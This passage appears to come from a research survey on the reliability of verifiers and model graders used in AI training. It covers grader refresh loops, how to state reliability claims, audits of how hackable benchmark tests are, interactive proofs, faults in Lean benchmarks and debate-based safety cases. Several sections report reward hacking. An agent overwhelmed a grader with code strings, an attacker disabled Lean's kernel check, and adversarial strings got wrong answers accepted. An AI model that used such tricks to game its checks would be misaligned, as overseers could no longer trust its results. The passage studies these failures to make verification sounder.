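The retraining experiments used small checkers and a condition that a program can decide exactly. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a large model grader or continue training a policy against a refreshed checker. A small experiment on text is consistent with the retraining results. A checker trained with only eight examples of the fault it was meant to detect had an AUC of 0.545. Adding eighty randomly chosen examples hardly changed this, while adding eighty examples of the fault raised it to 0.606.

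### Refresh loops in use

The simplest way to refresh a verifier is to patch it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as a reward learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the model grader and led it to accept wrong outputs. Adding a style check ended this behaviour in later runs. A patch removes the error that someone noticed but gives no estimate of the errors that remain.

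*Verifine* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) describes a more systematic loop for models that reason about driving scenes. A small grader model supplies the reward, while a second, fixed evaluator compares the policy's reasoning with human-checked answers. Every 150 training steps, the system compares the two sets of scores. If the fixed evaluator's scores stop improving, or the grader's scores rise while the evaluator's do not, people score a selection of the latest policy's outputs. The system then revises the grader's instructions and trains a new small grader to follow them.

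The set of human-scored outputs keeps old cases as new ones are added, and it deliberately includes bad outputs. The system accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with people on the new cases without reducing it much on the old ones. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend a similar fix.

The first grader's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on test cases from the first round. On cases from the policy trained against it, the correlation was 0.07, and it rose to 0.74 after the refresh. The drop overstates the decline on average outputs, because the second set concentrated on difficult scenes and on cases where the grader and people disagreed. The grader's accuracy on the policy's ordinary outputs remains unknown without a random sample drawn with known probabilities.

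Refreshing the grader improved training. Because the loop also changes which training examples are used, the researchers also compared the graders using randomly chosen examples for each. The untrained policy scored 60.6 with the fixed evaluator. Training against the first grader lowered the score to 58.7, while training against the second and third graders raised it to 65.3 and 68.5. The fixed evaluator had learned from model-written scores that used the same kind of criteria as the grader, so it may share some of the grader's errors.

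The final grader's correlation with human scores was 0.82, measured on outputs of the untrained policy and of the policy trained against the first grader. The researchers did not collect a new test set from the policy trained against the final grader.

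## What a well-posed reliability claim states

Someone who plans to use the driving grader on a new policy needs to know which policies produced the outputs used to measure its correlation of 0.82. A complete reliability claim includes this and a few other facts, so that a reader can tell what the figure covers and when it stops applying.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a team tests a model grader on 1,000 answers to math problems, 600 correct and 400 wrong. The grader accepts 576 of the correct answers and 36 of the wrong ones, so it judges 940 answers correctly. A complete report of this result would look like this.

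| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Model grader, version 2.1, with its full prompt; accepts scores of 0.8 or more |
| Reference standard | Majority verdict of three mathematicians, which is wrong on an estimated 2% of answers |
| Outputs | One answer to each of 1,000 olympiad problems, from a named policy at training step 400 |
| Selection and training | Single draws, unfiltered, from a policy that never trained against this grader |
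| Errors | Accepts 96% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy 94%, give or take 1.5 points; false-positive rate between about 6.5% and 12% |
| Expiry | A new grader version or prompt, a new source of problems, further training of the policy, or selection by the grader's score |

A well-posed reliability claim states the verifier's settings as well as its name, because the settings can affect the result just as much. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them.

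Errors in the reference standard limit what agreement can show about a grader's accuracy. If the mathematicians' verdicts are wrong on 2% of answers, a grader that agrees with them on 94% is correct on between 92% and 96%. Its accuracy is 92% if it repeats all their mistakes and 96% if it avoids them all. Some reference standards have much higher error rates. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on steps of mathematical reasoning. With 11% of labels wrong, 94% agreement could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 83% to 95%.

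A claim also has to identify the kind of output, even when the task stays the same. Wan and colleagues describe a robotics project in which one verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video of robots and model-generated video of the same tasks. The developers attributed the difference to visual artifacts in the generated video, not to the difficulty of the tasks.

A reliability claim should state the two error rates separately because different uses tolerate different errors. When a verifier filters training examples for a robot, a false acceptance teaches the robot to fail, while a false rejection only discards usable data. Wan and colleagues also separate uses by where the candidates come from. Filtering a fixed collection or ranking finished policies mostly needs good average accuracy, because nobody produced those candidates to score well with the verifier. Good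 average accuracy is not enough for a training reward or a check that decides in real time whether a robot may move, because a single type of wrong output that reliably scores well can make either useless.

The expiry conditions follow from the claim's other parts, since a change in any of them can change the figure. Some changes are easy to overlook. For example, Wan and colleagues point out that an error margin calibrated on unfiltered outputs becomes invalid when the outputs are filtered by a verifier's score. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) treats a safety classifier's adherence to its operator's written policy as a claim that must stay justified while the classifier is in use. It therefore estimates the correctness of the classifier's verdicts during deployment, in addition to any test before release.

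### Three forms of the claim

Even with every part filled in, "94% accurate" can mean three things. An average claim covers one named distribution $P$. A budgeted claim covers every distribution in a set $\mathcal{B}(P)$ that someone could reach from $P$ with a stated amount of effort or change. A guarantee covers every prompt and output. In symbols, with $\epsilon$ as the tolerated error:

$$\text{Average:}\quad \mathrm{accuracy}_P(V)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

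$$\text{Budgeted:}\quad \mathrm{accuracy}_Q(V)\ge 1-\epsilon\ \text{ for every } Q \text{ in } \mathcal{B}(P)$$

$$\text{Guarantee:}\quad V(x,y)=V^*(x,y)\ \text{ for every } (x,y)$$

For the invented grader, the three forms look very different.

| Form | What the team could claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average | On new single answers from this policy to problems of this kind, the grader is right about 94% of the time | A random sample of those answers, with reference labels |
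| Budgeted | If anyone draws eight such answers per problem and keeps one by any rule, the grader is right about the kept answers at least 54% of the time | The same sample, plus a proof of how much the budget can raise the error rate |
| Guarantee | The grader never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one, whoever wrote it | A proof about the grader itself, which no sample can replace |

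The 54% comes from the best-of-N bound. The grader's error rate is 7.5% at the upper end of the margin, and keeping one of eight draws can raise it to at most $1-0.925^8$, or 46%. Both the 94% and the 54% come from the same 1,000 answers, but the 54% is lower because it covers every selection rule, not only the case of no selection. Neither figure applies if a developer trains the policy, because training falls outside the budget.

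### Budgets of search

To use the best-of-N and KL bounds, a developer must know how far the output distribution can move. Developers often know instead how hard someone will look for the verifier's mistakes, such as how many attempts an attacker gets. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied such budgets to the tests of SWE-bench Verified. In an earlier version of the audit, quoted by Gupta and Joshi, an attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks in one attempt. Letting the attacker iterate, with nothing else changed, raised this to 28.5%.

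Rajan has since revised the audit. The new version runs each passing patch beside the project's own fix on 6 to 12 inputs and counts a task as hackable only if the two behave differently. This removed three of the 14 tasks that the first version had counted, because the only patch that passed on them was the real fix. The revised results for 49 tasks depend heavily on the attacker.

| Attacker | Tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch |
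|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the real fix | 11 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown none of the real fix | 14, 18 and 15 in three runs (32% on average) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the real fix | 28, 29 and 28 in three runs (58% on average) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the real fix, best result of three runs for each task | 35 (71%) |

The tests are the same in every row, so Rajan treats the rate as a property of the tests and the attacker together. He recommends naming the attacker and repeating the runs. The rate also depends on what counts as wrong, since some patches that behave differently from the official fix may be acceptable alternatives. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the 58% fell to 22%.

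An attack rate also differs from the share of ordinary passing outputs that are wrong. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker beat the tests on 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches submitted by five leading models, the audit confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. The tests may be good enough for ranking those models, but someone who plans to train a model against them has more reason to fix the nine tasks.

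A budgeted claim needs an upper limit on the damage that any attacker with a given budget can do, but attack results only show that some attacker with that budget can do at least a certain amount. Cryptographers prove upper limits of this kind. *VRMaaS* (2026), which applies cryptographic methods to reward models, explains the standard terms. A "proof" convinces a verifier even if the party making the claim has unlimited computing power, while an "argument" only has to withstand parties whose computing time stays within a polynomial limit. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) notes that most research on proof systems now concerns the case where computing power is limited. The limits proved in that research usually rest on an assumption that some computation is too hard to carry out. Nobody has a comparable assumption about how hard it is to find an answer that fools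 a language model.

A repaired grader therefore has to be tested with a new search for failures. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which researchers looked for short strings that make a model grader accept a wrong answer. Retraining the grader on the strings they found cut its average number of false acceptances during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented every policy collapse. A new search against the retrained graders still found strings that got 9% to 31% of wrong answers accepted. The retraining therefore supported only the claim that the graders resisted the strings already found.

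### Finding no errors

Fuzzing is a less demanding kind of search, in which a program generates many awkward inputs to find ones that another program mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for arithmetic answers, structured commands to software tools, and code. Ray wrote a deliberately lax version and a strict version of each verifier and ran both on the same generated outputs. The lax versions accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs, respectively, while the strict versions accepted none.

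Ray points out that this zero holds only for the generated cases, not for every possible output. The strict verifiers fix the same bugs that those cases exercise, so the zero is unsurprising. In another test, a simulated attacker chose from a fixed pool of answer templates. It beat the careless arithmetic verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials and within four tries in all of them. It never beat the strict one, but more tries would not let it produce anything outside the pool.

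A verifier can also reach a false-positive rate of zero by rejecting everything. When Ray ran jsonschema, an open-source tool for checking structured data, on 80 wrong commands, it accepted none. It could not parse any of them, so the test did not measure whether it could tell wrong commands from right ones. Ray therefore recommends reporting the false-positive rate together with how many outputs the verifier could parse and how many it accepted.

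A report of "no errors found" should come with the search method, its budget and the number of cases, just as an accuracy figure should come with the outputs it was measured on. In Rajan's tests, an AI agent spent up to an hour on each of 61 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing, trying to get a wrong result past the automatic grader, and failed on all of them. Rajan then corrupted correct results in known ways, for instance by rescaling the numbers or replacing them with invalid values. Of 40 graders tested this way, five accepted results that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it passed tables whose other entries were invalid. The agent had attempted four of these five tasks without getting a wrong result accepted.

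### Guarantees for every output

In some settings, reliability does belong to the verifier. The clearest theory of such settings is the theory of interactive proofs, from computational complexity. A prover of unlimited power tries to convince a verifier of limited power that a statement is true. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, give the two standard conditions. Completeness means that some prover can get every true statement accepted with high probability. Soundness means that no prover can get a false one accepted except with a small probability $\epsilon_s$:

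$$\text{for every false statement } x \text{ and every prover } P^*,\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts}]\le\epsilon_s.$$

The probability here comes only from the verifier's random choices. The condition does not average over statements or provers, so the rate stays at or below $\epsilon_s$ regardless of who writes the proofs or how much training or selection is involved.

In a standard example, a prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so every prover has to guess and is right half the time. A false claim therefore survives 23 rounds with a probability of $2^{-23}$,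 about one in eight million. Shu and colleagues set this as the largest soundness error allowed in their benchmark.

Many proofs need only one message, a certificate that the prover sends and the verifier checks step by step. Shu and colleagues treat three tools as verifiers of this kind: Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs; Dafny, which checks that programs meet their specifications; and DRAT, a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution. If the checking program has no bugs, an incorrect proof does not pass, whether a student, a language model or an adversary wrote it.

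The verifier can even be a person, provided that someone can bound the person's error rate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes how a person with limited time can check a language model's claim. One example uses Freivalds' method for checking whether a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$. The person picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. A wrong $C$ passes each check with a probability of at most one half. If the person also makes a mistake in 2% of checks, a wrong product passes each check at most 52% of the time and passes five in a row at most 4% of the time. A correct product passes all five at least 90% of the time, since $0.98^5$ is about 0.90. The 4% bound holds for every wrong matrix the model could supply, because it follows from the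 structure of the check and needs no sample of past matrices.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines soundness for a trained verifier in the same way, as rejecting every incorrect solution to every problem. But tests can only sample solutions. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model used as a verifier can miss flawed arguments and reject sound ones when a question is near the limit of its knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. Zhang and colleagues would allow a model as a checker in their protocol only if someone could bound its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses.

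Requiring soundness can also make a trained verifier far less useful. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies algorithms that learn to check reasoning steps by choosing among $n$ candidate verifiers. An algorithm that may both accept wrong steps and reject correct ones can learn with only on the order of $\log n$ mistakes. For some sets of candidates, an algorithm that must never accept a wrong step rejects at least $n-1$ correct ones. With 1,024 candidates, that is roughly ten mistakes compared with at least 1,023.

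### From the question to the formal statement

Proof checkers verify formal statements, but people usually ask questions in ordinary language, and the checker's guarantee does not cover the translation from one to the other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, including 398 that a machine could certify, such as a counterexample to a statement that was supposed to be true. The rest are warnings that a person needs to review, and the total counts some problems more than once because the variants overlap.

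Some of the faults are subtle. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula that uses subtraction can change its meaning without causing an error. One problem in the CombiBench set had contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive anything. Other translations left out an assumption and made the statement false, so no prover could solve it. These faults can therefore raise or lower benchmark scores.

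*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) measured how much such faults reduce the accuracy of a complete system. On the miniF2F benchmark, the best published translator of informal problems had a reported accuracy of 97%, and the best prover solved 69% of the formal statements. If those rates held when the two were combined, the full pipeline would solve about 67% of the problems, but it solved about 36%. The formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the problems, and the best result on a corrected benchmark was 70%.

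The software around the checker can fail as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a search command report success when the kernel, the small core program that checks each proof, had not accepted a proof. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. In Rajan's audit, an attacker got a Lean task accepted by writing a custom command that turned off the kernel's check. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) notes that a large Lean project can compile even though its central theorem depends on "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, or is weaker than the theorem in the paper it formalizes.

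Checking a translation also takes a verifier, usually an imperfect one. *Fyan* (2026) tests a language-model audit of translations on 300 pairs of informal and formal statements, half of which experts had labelled as unfaithful. The audit wrongly flagged 39 of the 150 faithful pairs. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. The proof checker at the end should accept no incorrect proof, but that guarantee covers only the last step, and the system's precision is 84.5%. An honest claim about such a system is therefore a claim about its average reliability, and it has to name the source of the questions and the translator.

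### Reporting protocols and safety cases

Two surveys propose lists of what researchers should report about a verifier. Gupta and Joshi's list is for language models trained with automatic checks, and Wan and colleagues' list is for robots. In the table, a "rollout" is one recorded attempt at a task.

| Part of the claim | Gupta and Joshi | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Identity, version, settings for extracting answers | Not on the list |
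| Reference standard | Audited labels | Agreement with people and between two people, with the number of labels |
| Outputs | The policy's own, at the start and end of training | Type and number of rollouts; error on a robot absent from the training data |
| Errors | Both error rates, and whether errors are random or systematic | Both error rates; match between scores and success rates |
| Search | Adversarial tests of model graders | Wrong outputs found by searching for ones the verifier accepts |
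| Training | A trusted reward recorded beside the training reward | Verifier error at first and last checkpoints; share of the reward gain that outside verifiers confirm |

To compute the share of confirmed gain, a developer scores the first and last checkpoints with the training verifier, scores them again with verifiers that played no part in training, and divides the second gain by the first. When Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics, its acceptance rate rose by 22 points but its true accuracy did not change, so the ratio is 0 with the answer key as the outside check. Neither list includes the size of a search or when a figure expires, so even a complete entry could leave out whether the adversarial tests took ten attempts or ten thousand.

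Safety cases use such figures. A safety case sets out the evidence and reasoning behind a claim that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. In training, two AI systems debate an answer, and a model that simulates a human judge picks the winner. The argument is that training leaves the system wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit $\epsilon$, and that the company can tolerate errors at that rate.

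This claim is about an average, and Buhl and colleagues limit where it applies. They restrict the questions to research topics on which they expect people to be less biased, and they confine the agent to an offline data centre that the company regularly resets. Since they cannot tell which errors will remain, they assume each one does the worst possible damage. They also say the argument for a stable error rate fails where a few mistakes could be catastrophic.

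The judges are the weakest part of the evidence, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts to secure. They argue that random mistakes should average out during training, so they ask for limits only on systematic ones. One limit is on how far human judges stray from the truth, and the other is on how far the simulated judge strays from the humans. Trial debates on questions with known answers could support the first limit, but Buhl and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) shows how much accuracy can depend on the question. The share of human judges who reached the right verdict on its four mystery stories was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. An average would hide the fact that most judges were wrong about one story.

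Buhl and colleagues propose repeated debates on each of the agent's final research papers, with the company using a paper only if it passes every debate. The repetition helps less if the debates share mistakes. Han calculates an example in which half of all outputs are correct, a check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two checks on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. After ten checks, 1.8% of the surviving outputs are wrong, compared with about 6 in a million if the checks were independent. If 10% of the wrong outputs pass every time, no number of checks can improve the odds of a correct output more than tenfold. A safety case that relies on repeated checks should therefore report their correlation, measured on the agent's own mistakes.

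### Is the point trivial?

An average depends on the population it was measured on, whether it comes from a verifier, a drug trial or an opinion poll. Some reliability figures are not averages, such as the limit of one in eight million in the network example, which holds for every prover. An engineer can sometimes choose a verifier with such a limit. Verifiers also differ from polls and drug trials because policies train against them.

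Published work does not always observe this point. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined model graders that decide whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful content. Researchers validate these graders on ordinary material, then use them on outputs that an attack has distorted. Against human labels on such outputs, the graders did only slightly better on average than a coin flip, so a reported rise in an attack's success may be a rise in the grader's false positives. The Lean bug is a counterexample to a survey, mentioned by Gupta and Joshi, that presents automatic checks as having practically eliminated reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Practice looks better in robotics, where Wan and colleagues audited 13 evaluation resources and found that for 11 of them, the verifier's error had been measured on the kind of data it goes on to judge.

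### Judges that are better on everything tried

A more practical objection is that some judges are plainly better than others. If one judge beats another on every set of outputs anyone has tried, a developer should use the better one, and long lists of conditions only get in the way.

Comparisons of this kind are often sound. Rajan ran the same attack with the same model against the tests of four benchmarks. It succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science. The samples are large enough to show that the tests in SWE-bench Pro V2 are easier to fool than those in either Terminal-Bench benchmark, at least for this attacker. A gap like this matters when choosing between verifiers.

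A verifier that is more accurate on every set tried may still not be the better one for training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based grader that was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. They also cite a reward model that resisted one kind of deliberate attack but failed when a policy trained against it. Bigger models are not reliably safer either, since some large graders accepted answers that contained only a stock opening phrase.

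The claim "better on all outputs" holds, for fixed sets of outputs, if grader A makes only mistakes that grader B also makes. A developer can test this by running both graders on the same outputs and counting the ones that only one grader gets wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 outputs A is wrong on 40 and B on 60, and that 25 of these errors are shared. A is more accurate by two percentage points, but it gets 15 outputs wrong that B gets right, while B gets 35 wrong that A gets right. If outputs like those 15 became 2.4 times as common relative to the 35, B would be more accurate. Keeping the best of three draws can triple an output's probability, so even a small amount of selection could put B ahead.

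If B had been right on none of A's errors, A's lead would be much harder to reverse. Even then, the result would apply only to the outputs tested, not to those of a policy trained against A. A useful comparison therefore reports both counts (15 and 35 here), the generators that wrote the outputs, and any selection applied to those outputs.
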